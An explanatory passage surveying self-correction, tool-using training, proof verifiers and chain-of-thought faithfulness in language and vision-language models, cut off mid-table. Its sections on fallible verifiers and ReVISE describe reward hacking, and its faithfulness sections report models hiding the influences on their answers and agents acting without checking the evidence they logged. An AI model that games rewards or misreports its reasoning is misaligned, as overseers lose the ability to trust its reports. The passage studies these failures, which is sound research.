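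The results on code are stronger. Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on MBPP but still gained 12.2 points from revision on HumanEval. Pair-SFT repaired a fixed set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2 nearly as well as SCoRe did (59.8% against 60.6%), yet it lost accuracy when it revised its own programs. Testing a model on another model's errors can therefore give the wrong idea of how well it corrects its own.

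Both stages contributed to SCoRe's gain from revision on MATH, which fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without Stage I and to 2.6 without the bonus. The researchers had trained SCoRe for a single revision, and further rounds helped little. Accuracy on MATH rose only slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off, whereas it would have reached about 81% by the tenth if c and γ had stayed constant.

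### Learning to search and to run code

SCoRe trained a model to revise its answers without new evidence. In 2025, several groups let a model use a tool during training, so that the same model learned when to call the tool, how to interpret the result and what to do next.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to search. The model reasons, then generates a query between two markers. Software pauses the model, retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the context, which also contains the question, everything the model has generated so far and all passages retrieved earlier. The model can then search again or answer, up to a fixed number of actions. If it does neither, the software inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and that the model should rethink.

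The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the key and 0 otherwise. Queries and reasoning are not scored, and the model is not prompted to check its work. The researchers excluded the retrieved Wikipedia passages from the training calculation so that the model learned only from tokens it generated. Without this step, average accuracy over seven question sets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

Jin and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions without search. It averaged 27.6%, compared with 43.1% for Search-R1. A model without further training that received passages retrieved with the original question averaged 30.4%, so the gain needed both search and training. But on Bamboogle, a small set of multi-hop questions, the 3-billion-parameter base model scored higher after training without search (22.4%) than after training with it (8.8%).

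*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does much the same with a Python interpreter. It first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on solutions in which code replaced hand calculation, then applied reinforcement learning. When the model finishes a block of code, a sandbox runs it and returns the output or error message, and the model continues. The reward is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. There is no extra reward for code that runs, partly to discourage reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing the intended task.

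On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, ReTool scored 67.0%. The same base model scored 40.0% after reinforcement learning with text alone, even though it trained for more than twice as long. Fine-tuning with the interpreter but no reinforcement learning gave 40.9%. On the 2025 problems, the three scores were 49.3%, 36.7% and 34.5%, in the same order.

These comparisons measure how much the tool helps, which is not quite the same as how much correction helps. Feng and colleagues show the model calling an undefined function named "greedy", reading the error message and producing a version that ran, although none of its training examples were designed to teach this. But an interpreter also does exact arithmetic, which may account for more of the gain than correction does. In the CRITIC experiments, few of the wrong programs had produced an error message. Neither paper reports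 how often revision fixed a wrong draft or introduced an error into a correct one.

Imitation may work better when the examples include a tool's response. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) describes ToolMaster, which fine-tunes a model on traces that contain tool trials and corrected mistakes. The correction steps mattered most on the hardest tasks. This is plausible because an error message can expose a new mistake as well as an old one.

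A policy trained this way can also depend heavily on its tools. *MLToolBench* (2026) tested agents that develop machine-learning systems using diagnostic tools. The 35-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 69.2% of runs on tasks like those in training and 48% on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers withheld a fifth of the diagnostics from each training attempt, the success rates fell to 58% and 36%. The agent evidently learned less from practicing with missing tools, rather than becoming more adaptable.

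### Generator, verifier and reviser

Research problems in mathematics have no known answers to check against, and a proof can run for pages. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which uses Gemini Deep Think as a generator, a verifier and a reviser. The generator proposes a solution, and the verifier checks it for flaws, working in ordinary mathematical prose. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes three possible verdicts. A correct solution becomes the final answer, one with minor faults goes to the reviser and then back to the verifier, and a critically flawed one sends the generator back to the start. The system can search the web to check citations, and it can give up on a problem, which saves mathematicians from reading bad proofs.

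In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released FirstProof, ten questions from their own research whose solutions they had not yet published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia with different base models and no human help. Both returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. For each of the six, a majority of the experts consulted judged at least one solution correct, although the vote on Problem 8 was five to two.

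That best-of-two score relies on people to pick the better solution. Taken singly, nine of the 12 solutions were correct, counting the disputed one. The three failures show what the verifier missed:

- On Problem 5, one version used an archaic meaning of a technical term, so it answered a different question.
- On Problem 7, one version used a rule about Euler characteristics (a number that describes a shape) without the finiteness assumptions that the rule needs.
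- On Problem 8, one version's argument was inadequate.

The researchers also gave every output to Gemini 3 Deep Think, with a prompt to act as a journal reviewer. It rejected one solution to Problem 3. It marked the bad proof for Problem 7 as fixable and revised it, but the revised proof was still critically flawed.

Problem 7 also took about ten times more computation than Aletheia had needed on any earlier problem, partly because candidates kept failing verification. Repeated attempts raise the risk of accepting a bad proof. If a verifier wrongly accepts a bad proof with probability f, and the generator submits n independent bad proofs, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, or 64% when f = 5% and n = 20. One case can't confirm that this happened here, but a proof accepted on the twentieth attempt deserves more suspicion than one accepted on the first.

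A stricter verifier can do better. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system that keeps its prover and verifier in separate contexts, because a shared context had led to circular reasoning. With GPT-5.5, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. That is a good record, but a verifier whose approvals were wrong 16% of the time would still match it one time in twenty. People also approve flawed proofs. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI selected its best FirstProof solutions with limited human supervision, reported six, and then withdrew one as logically flawed.

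The loop itself clearly improves results. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites a verify-and-refine pipeline that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the same models solved without it. However, using a separate verifier helps less if it cannot follow the generator's argument. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a stronger model from another family was 3.5 points better than the generator at choosing among the generator's answers, while a weaker one was 2.3 points worse.

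### What proof checkers and tests guarantee

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey 1,250 papers and rank sources of feedback by reliability, from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of its own work. They observe that systems improve most where the feedback is most reliable.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts only proofs written in a formal language. It tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If the checker is sound and the proof adds no assumptions, the formal statement is a theorem, regardless of the quality of the accompanying explanation. Lean would have rejected the proof for Problem 7 because the missing finiteness assumptions would have left a gap.

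But the checker can't test whether the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, the task might be to find positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³, which is impossible. If the person or model translating it into Lean leaves out "positive", a prover can submit 0, 0 and 0, and the checker will correctly accept it. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything can be proved from them. The misreading of Problem 5 could also pass the check, as a valid proof of the wrong statement. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

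Tests guarantee less than proofs because they cover only the inputs someone chose. One HumanEval task is to count the even and odd digits of an integer. SCoRe's first program worked on 123 but crashed on −12 because it tried to read the minus sign as a digit. The revised program removed the sign first. If the tests had used only positive numbers, the first program would have passed, and a loop that stops at the first pass would never have revised it. Reflexion, which writes its own tests, accepted wrong programs for the same reason.

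### What a fallible verifier teaches

When a verifier supplies the reward in training, the model can learn to produce whatever the verifier mistakenly accepts, whereas a mistake in filtering finished outputs lets through only one bad answer.

Suppose that a verifier accepts right answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. A model with accuracy p then earns an average reward of

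ps + (1 − p)f = f + p(s − f)

As long as s is greater than f, a more accurate model receives more reward. Random errors therefore slow learning but don't change its direction.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. Take a hard problem that the model solves 20% of the time, with s = 95% and f = 5%. The average reward for an honest attempt is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. If the verifier accepts some style of wrong answer 40% of the time, such as a confident proof that skips the difficult step, the average reward for that style is 0.40. Training will favour it, and the verifier's approval rate will rise while accuracy falls. For code, the equivalent is a program that returns the expected outputs of known tests without solving the task.

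Training on an outdated answer key can reward a model for ending its search too early. If a model were trained on the benchmark that still listed Darryl Keen as Hertfordshire's chief fire officer, it would get full reward for stopping at his name and none for continuing to search until it found his successor.

Jin and colleagues avoided a learned reward model for Search-R1 partly because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward. This is possible only where a program can check the final answer. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that models trained on rewards they supply themselves end up hacking their judges. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes one countermeasure for proofs. A model verifier grades each proof against a rubric, a second model checks the verifier's work, and the grades are used to train a generator to criticise and repair its own proofs. The second model makes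 the reward harder to exploit, but it is also a language model, and a proof whose flaws both models miss still gets full marks.

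## 2022 to 2026: what the recorded steps reveal

Every loop described so far, prompted or trained, can leave a record, or trace, of its thoughts, actions, observations and critiques. Developers often present this trace as a benefit in itself. Yao and colleagues argued in 2022 that people reading a ReAct trace can distinguish the model's own knowledge from outside information, and can inspect the thoughts "to understand the decision basis of model actions".

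Claims of this kind, often grouped under "interpretability", combine three benefits. A trace may show a reader where a fact came from, which step went wrong, or why the model acted as it did, but it can show one of these without the others.

### One short trace

One of the worked examples in ReAct's HotpotQA prompt names two documentaries, *The Saimaa Gesture* and *Adam Clayton Powell*, and asks which of them covers rock groups from Finland. A search for "Adam Clayton Powell" finds no page with that name but lists similar titles, including the film. The result of a second search describes the film as a 1989 documentary about an African-American politician. In its final thought, the agent concludes from this that the documentary about Finnish rock groups must be *The Saimaa Gesture*, and it submits that answer.

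A person wrote this example, but suppose a model had produced it. The log would show that the description of the first film came from Wikipedia and that the agent never searched for *The Saimaa Gesture*. If the answer turned out to be wrong, a reader would quickly find the weak step, where the agent ruled out one film without checking the other.

A reader could not tell from the log why the model chose that title. The reason stated in the thought is elimination, but the model might have drawn on information about the film in its training data, or associated Saimaa, a lake in Finland, with the word "Finnish". This is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what caused the output.

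*Project Ariadne* (2026) defines a test for this. A researcher replaces one step with a thought that contradicts it, has the agent regenerate everything after that step, and compares the new answer with the original. In this example, the replacement could be that *Adam Clayton Powell* is the film about Finnish rock groups. If the model still answered *The Saimaa Gesture*, the elimination argument probably had little effect on its choice.

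### Two early claims

Yao and colleagues informally demonstrated such an edit. In an ALFWorld game that ReAct had failed, a person deleted an invented sentence from the thought at step 17 and added hints to the thought at step 23. The agent's later thoughts and actions followed the edits, and it completed the task. Editing two thoughts was much less work than typing dozens of actions.

The ALFWorld runs used greedy decoding, so repeating the game without the edits should have produced the same failure. The edits therefore very probably caused the change. But this was one game, and the researchers left a systematic study for later. The hints also gave the agent extra help. The demonstration shows that a person can steer an agent by editing its thoughts, but it does not show that the unedited thoughts reflected the real reasons for its actions.

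Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present *ORCA*, a loop that checks a VLM's answers against other vision models. ORCA stores its queries, the replies and its decisions, and they argue that this makes its decision-making auditable. The claim is reasonable for tracing where facts came from. The language model that runs the loop receives only text from the vision models, so a complete log contains all the visual evidence it had. For example, a reader could find out which vision model had reported a person who was not in the picture.

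The rest of the claim is untested. Yu and colleagues evaluate ORCA on ordinary images and on manipulated images, with and without a defence applied to the latter. These experiments measure accuracy and hallucination, but not whether people find errors more reliably with the traces or whether changing a logged step changes the answer.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

Most faithfulness experiments plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added hints such as an answer attributed to an expert. The hints changed models' answers to reasoning questions, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

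Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. They looked for questions where a cue, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B", switched the model's answer to the suggested one. A second model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence, and merely repeating the cue did not count. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base.

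The models acknowledged other cues much less often. In one test, the researchers planted an answer in the conversation as if the model had given it, then asked the model to reconsider. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the planted answer's influence only 6% of the time. In another test, a user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" Acknowledgment rates were near zero for every model.

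These two cues most resemble the prompt in a self-correction loop, which asks the model to review an earlier answer. Experiments by Huang and colleagues in 2023 showed that such a prompt can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The trace might contain only an argument for the new answer, with no sign that the prompt caused the change.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six types of hint on multiple-choice questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length and apparent care are poor signs of faithfulness. Reinforcement learning based on final answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

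Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, both without a hint and with each of the same six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

The exact percentages depend on how the answers are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 changed answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on which text is examined. A keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a short answer omits most of the reasoning. Either way, a log that keeps only final answers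 would miss most of these acknowledgements.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard benchmarks, for example in cases where a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely so.

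### Changing the thoughts

An agent can rely mostly on its chain of thought even when that chain omits one influence on its answer. To find out whether an agent uses its thoughts, researchers have to change them. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this with an agent that had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. The agent occasionally received a message that a file's lock had been toggled, without the lock's current state. It had to work out that state from the history, which stayed in its context.

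The researchers saved 400 decision points for each of two models and varied the text just before the next command. The table shows the share of attempted moves and deletions that targeted a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 46.6 | 39.6 |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1 | 40.0 |
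| Accurate table of every file's state | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8 | 4.3 |

As in the 2022 experiments by Wei and colleagues, dots did not work as well as written reasoning. More surprisingly, an accurate table of the locks helped much less than the model's own reasoning, and the models often moved files that the table listed as locked. Some of the percentages come from few attempts (the 5.8% is 3 out of 52), but the gap is large for both models.

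Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With the reasoning it generated for each history, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and the locked file in none. When they gave it the locked history with its reasoning from the unlocked one, it moved the file in 43 pairs, following the reasoning even though the history contradicted it.

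However, when the researchers edited only the explicit statements about the lock, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The agent apparently followed the conclusion and plan in its reasoning and relied little on the sentence that looked like its reason. As an exception to the main result, swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B if the lock had been toggled since the start, though it still redirected Qwen3-8B.

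Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as an agent that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. They did this 396 times at each of three points in the reasoning, forcing the model to choose a move immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that the transplanted reasoning had originally led to, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made for that prompt.

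Okcu and colleagues added one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the forced choice in every case where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

These results show that altered reasoning can change an action, but not that the original reasoning produced the original action in the way it appeared to. Okcu and colleagues forced a choice at many points in the reasoning and found that the preferred move typically settled about halfway through. In almost all of the 753 decisions where the text explicitly committed to a move, the preference had settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. Text that appears to show a model making a decision may therefore come after the model has already made it.

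A model's answer depends more closely on its recorded steps when a program carries out the last step. If the model writes out an intermediate structure and a tool computes the answer from it, an edit to the structure carries through to the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) reports that answers followed edited structures substantially better with this arrangement than when the model did the final computation itself. The model may still have built the original structure for reasons it did not record.

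### Changing the observations

In a loop with tools, researchers can also change the evidence. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent should check certain records before acting. In 43 cases, they made one decisive record unavailable. Three agents, based on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, became 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, so the record did influence them. But they still acted in about half the cases.

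In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the log included a call to the tool that should have supplied that record. Someone checking only for that call could have concluded that the agent had verified the facts. A useful check would cover what the tool returned and whether it was enough to justify the action.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found a different mismatch, between how models judge search results and what they do next. They gave ReAct agents a search tool that could silently start returning irrelevant paragraphs. When asked, the models correctly called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. The rest of the time, they generally kept searching until they ran out of steps.

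Stopping would often have helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 such questions on its own, but got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point. The judgements that the open-weight models stated in their thoughts matched their replies to the separate question in 87% to 96% of cases. So when an agent thought a result was irrelevant, it was usually right, but it did not act on that thought.

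In these experiments, the agents recognised that the search was failing. Even when Zhang and colleagues showed some of the smaller models a running count of useless results, the models did not use it to decide when to stop. This suggests a different explanation for ReAct's tendency to repeat failed steps, which Yao and colleagues had classed as a reasoning error.

### Explaining an error afterwards

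Loops such as Reflexion rely on a model's explanations of its own failures. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) compared such explanations with the quality of the models' judgements. Lee asked six models to match three handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, and the weaker models usually attributed it to an adult. Lee then revealed the ages and asked each model to explain its choices.

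DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, with a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114. When it saw the texts without background information, it was also the least accurate model, at 23% (guessing would give 33%), and the most confident, at 88% on average.

Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as reports of how the model reached its judgement. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a model with poor judgement can still give a fluent explanation of its own errors. Lee did not test whether stereotyping caused the errors, so a model that says it stereotyped people may be correct. But the model had just seen the right ages, which would make a likely cause easy to guess. The study used only three texts and no tools, and each session was separate, so no explanation could improve a later answer.

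### Finding errors with an imperfect trace

Developers can often find errors from a record of tool calls and their results, even if it doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Software can make this record without relying on the model's account. Lin and colleagues located failures with a program that checked the task, the tool calls and the resulting changes, and ignored the model's reasoning. The ten agents they tested acted before gathering the required evidence in 37% to 67% of attempts at single-action tasks. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten succeeded at least 93% of the time. A developer would therefore do better to improve the agent's checks before acting than the actions themselves, even though, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, the logs do not show what the model relied on.

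Logs can also lead directly to a fix. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites work by Roh and Han, who found from tool-call logs that search agents often answered without reading the passages they had retrieved. A rule that rejected such answers raised accuracy.

The thoughts are also useful for diagnosis. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) examined the logs of three coding agents and found that one, RepairAgent, often produced redundant thoughts, especially in failed runs. A typical thought was that the last fix had failed and another was needed, with no explanation of why. A person or a program can detect this repetition without knowing its cause.

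Zhang and colleagues used such a signal to change the software around the agent so that, after five consecutive results the agent had judged useless, it could only answer. This raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The first version asked the model for a separate judgement after each search. A second version used less computation by looking for keywords in the agent's thoughts, and its success rate was within one point of the first version's for three of the four open-weight models. It did not help Qwen2.5-7B, whose thoughts rarely included a judgement.

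In an exploratory test, a program that counted the words each search result shared with the question did about as well as the agent's own judgements, so the agent's thoughts were not the only possible signal.

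## 2023 to 2026: checking what models say about images

When VLMs answer questions about a photograph, they often report objects that it does not show, even though the photograph is in their context. Researchers call this object hallucination.

### Why a model reports an absent object

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) had five early VLMs caption photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. When the prompt asked for a short caption, 32.7% of the captions by LLaVA, an open VLM, mentioned an absent object, compared with 13.0% for an older, smaller captioning model. When the prompt asked for a "brief description" instead, LLaVA's figure rose to 62.7%. Its captions also got longer, but length was not the only reason for the increase, because the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose too, from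 10.5% to 18.8%.

One likely cause is word patterns learned from text and captions. After "a dining table", the word "chairs" is a likely continuation even if the picture contains none. In four of the models, an average of 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects per image were among the ten most common objects in MSCOCO. In photographs of a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with a dining table. These two lists probably overlap, so the percentages cannot separate the effect of common objects from that of common pairings.

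Training data may make models mention absent objects more often. Li and colleagues point out that most of these models learned from long image descriptions written by text-only language models, and these descriptions may contain invented details. InstructBLIP, which learned mostly from shorter texts in public datasets, mentioned absent objects in only 3.7% of its short captions.

Models may also use the image badly. In *InEx*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its context. They found that hallucination was more likely when attention was spread widely over the text but concentrated on a few parts of the image. They suggest that a model can stay focused on a misleading visual detail, which is a different problem from ignoring the image.

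### POPE and the model that always says yes

Caption scores changed so much with the wording of the prompt that Li and colleagues designed a simpler test. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It asks six questions about each of 500 images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. One version of the test picks the absent objects at random, a second picks the most common objects in the dataset ("popular"), and a third picks the objects that most often appear alongside the image's real contents ("adversarial").

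A model that always answers yes gets the three present objects right and the three absent ones wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Its precision (the share of its yes answers that are right) is also 50%, and its recall (the share of present objects it confirms) is 100%. The main POPE metric, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 66.7%

A model can therefore score 66.7% without using the image. MultiModal-GPT scored almost exactly this, and LLaVA answered yes at least 95% of the time.

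InstructBLIP's accuracy was 88.7% on the random version, 81.4% on the popular version and 74.4% on the adversarial version. It correctly identified about 94% of present objects in all three, so nearly all of the drop came from false positives on absent objects. This is stronger evidence for the habit explanation than the caption counts are, because only the choice of absent objects changed.

### Woodpecker

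*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses other vision models to correct a VLM's answer, such as "The man is wearing a black hat," without retraining any of the models.

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the main objects, "man" and "hat".
2. The system asks whether each object is present and how many there are. GPT-3.5 adds questions about attributes, such as the hat's colour.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that can look for any named object, answers the questions about presence and number. BLIP-2, a model for answering questions about images, handles the rest.
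4. The system turns the replies into statements, such as "There is no hat."
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the answer to agree with these statements, changing as little as possible and adding the coordinates of each object.

These steps run once, in a fixed order, and check only what the answer mentions. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar system in which several models propose captions. A language model checks the captions with a detector and a question-answering model, then writes a final one.

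Yin and colleagues tested four VLMs on 300 POPE questions, half of them about absent objects. The table shows results for the random version, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Yes to present objects, before → after (of 150) | Yes to absent objects, before → after (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.0 | 87.7 | 126 → 118 | 18 → 5 |
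| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7 | 85.3 | 52 → 116 | 38 → 10 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0 | 86.3 | 142 → 117 | 106 → 8 |
| Otter | 72.3 | 86.7 | 137 → 118 | 70 → 8 |

The weaker models gained a lot, but four models that started more than 30 points apart finished within 2.4 points of one another, with almost the same number of yes answers. The corrected answers therefore seem to come mostly from the detector rather than the VLM. POPE scores also vary between studies. LLaVA scored only 54.4% on the random version in the original POPE experiments, probably because the model version or the prompt was different.

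Woodpecker did less well where its tools were weak. On MME, another set of yes-or-no questions, it raised LLaVA's score for colour from 78 to 155 out of 200, but its score for position only from 53 to 55. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is poor at judging positions and that GPT-3.5 may not work them out well from coordinates.

### When the detector is wrong

Woodpecker can make a correct answer wrong when its detector misses an object. For example, a VLM might be asked whether there is a dog in a street photograph and correctly say yes, though the dog is small and half hidden behind a bicycle. Woodpecker extracts "dog" and runs the detector, which finds nothing above its confidence threshold, so the system writes "There is no dog." GPT-3.5 has no access to the photograph and is instructed to follow the evidence, so it changes the answer to no.

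The table shows that correct answers were lost in this way. LLaVA's correct yes answers fell from 126 to 118, so Woodpecker overturned at least eight of them. If every change was from yes to no, it made 21 changes, of which 8 (38%) were wrong. For mPLUG-Owl, the same assumption gives 25 wrong changes out of 123 (20%). The detector was the same in both cases, but its "no" was more likely to be right when it overruled mPLUG-Owl, which answered yes to nearly everything. Always accepting the tool's answer is therefore a more reasonable rule for a weak model than for a strong one.

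### Asking the same model again

LogicCheckGPT, the method in *Logical Closed Loop* (2024), checks for hallucinated objects by questioning the VLM itself, without a detector. It asks about the attributes of an object the VLM has mentioned, then asks which object has those attributes. For example, if the VLM says that a clock is white and hangs above a door, the method asks what white object hangs above the door. If the VLM answers "a clock", the loop closes. The method treats an object as hallucinated when too few of its loops close.

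In one published example, a real clock had a closed-loop rate of 1.00 and an invented person had a rate of 0.25. In another, invented people and an invented handbag both had rates of zero. But the method missed some invented trees, because a model can guess that something with a brown trunk and green leaves is a tree without looking at the image.

Like self-consistency, this method misses errors that the model makes consistently. A detector can catch some of these errors because it makes different mistakes, but it also misses dogs that are partly hidden.

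*InEx* describes a loop in which one agent compares a model's answer with a detailed caption of the image. If they disagree, the model revises its answer, an editing model alters the image to fit the new answer, and another agent checks how closely the edited image matches the original. The loop stops when one of the checks passes or it reaches its limit. Yang and colleagues report improvements of 6.5% to 26.7% over earlier methods on hallucination benchmarks. But models produce both the caption and the edited image, so a mistake they share can still pass the checks.

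A model that checks its own answers may do better with one checking question than with several. In *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM, wrote and answered its own checking questions before deciding whether to keep an answer. On a benchmark of general questions about photographs, its accuracy was 43.4% without a check, 51.7% with one checking question, 50.6% with two and 50.2% with three. Each extra question gave the model another chance to make a mistake.

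### Do models check against the image?

*Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five small VLMs trained by reinforcement learning. Developers had reported "aha moments" in such models, where the model stops partway through its reasoning, writes that it has made a mistake and tries again. Each model generated four or eight answers to a problem, then picked one as the best, once with the image and once with only the question and the answers. The problems were 754 geometry questions and 1,000 questions from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures.

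Including the image raised accuracy in nine of the 20 comparisons, lowered it in ten and made no difference in one, for an average loss of about 0.1 points. The simpler reading of these results is that the image had no consistent effect, although Wu and colleagues describe the verifier as better without it. If the models had been checking their answers against visual evidence, removing the image should have lowered accuracy in nearly every comparison.

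That does not quite prove that the models ignored the image. The candidate answers often describe it, so a verifier without the image still gets some visual information from them. The effect of including the image also varied a lot. On MathVista with eight candidate answers, it helped three of the five models by 2.5 to 4.3 points.

A majority vote beat the verifier that was given the image in 19 of the 20 comparisons, partly because of a failure to follow instructions. The researchers found that VLAA-Thinker-3B, when asked to choose among four answers, tended to solve the problem again instead. It scored 27.5% on geometry this way, compared with 44.2% when it gave a single answer. The "aha moments" also helped little. When the final answer was wrong, one of the rejected answers was correct and contained such a moment in only 2.7% to 19.5% of cases, depending on the model.

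### ReVISE learns to doubt its tools

The survey *Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that follow a preset workflow from those that change their workflow in response to what they find. Woodpecker is of the first kind and always runs its steps in the same order. *Think, Look, and Revise* (Cheng, Goel and Bilen, 2026) presents ReVISE, a system of the second kind that learns when to call a tool and when to reject the result.

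ReVISE is a version of Qwen2.5-VL with four tools, which detect objects, enlarge part of the image, trace edges and estimate depth. At each step the model writes a thought and then either calls a tool or answers. In one example, the question is about the position of a "dark cave wall decor photo", but the detector returns a box around a different photo. The model compares the box with the question and the image, and identifies the error. It then sends a more specific query, checks the new box and answers.

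The model detects the mismatch itself, without a separate component, and writes the judgement in its thoughts. It learned to do this from about 4,000 examples that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, some by rewriting failed attempts. Gemini's instructions were to find the fault from visible clues, such as a box that covers the whole image, and never from the known answer. In some examples, the model retries a tool. In others, the tool fails and the model relies on its own view, or the model checks its answer without a tool. In a published trace, the software also adds a warning to each detection that it may be wrong, so some of the model's doubt may come from the prompt.

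If the detector misses the half-hidden dog, ReVISE could enlarge the area around the bicycle and run the detector again, or keep its original answer. But keeping the original answer would also preserve a hallucinated dog. The model has to decide whether it or the detector is wrong, and training can make that decision more reliable but can't guarantee that it is correct.

After training on the examples, the model underwent reinforcement learning on about 50,000 questions. The reward has four parts, for a correct answer, the right format, self-correction and drawing accurate boxes. The last two create odd incentives.

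If the trace contains the word "re-examine", the self-correction reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Without the word, the reward is 0. A model that is right with probability p therefore receives an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for using the word, whether or not it re-examines anything. This average is positive whenever p is above one half, and highest on easy questions, which need the least correction.

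The reward for boxes uses IoU (intersection over union), which is 1 when a predicted box matches the true one and 0 when they do not overlap. For one object, it is

IoU_final + max(0, IoU_final − IoU_first)

A model whose first and final boxes both have an IoU of 0.8 receives a reward of 0.8, while one that improves from 0 to 0.8 receives 1.6, so the reward encourages a bad first box. Kumar and colleagues had worried about the same kind of deliberate failure when they designed SCoRe. No published ablation tests whether ReVISE learned either trick.

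The table shows accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model. CV-Bench and BLINK-HARD test perception, including depth and spatial relations. ReVPT is an earlier system that learned to use tools without examples of correction.

| Version (3B) | CV-Bench (%) | BLINK-HARD (%) | CountBench (%) | MathVista (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.6 | 41.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
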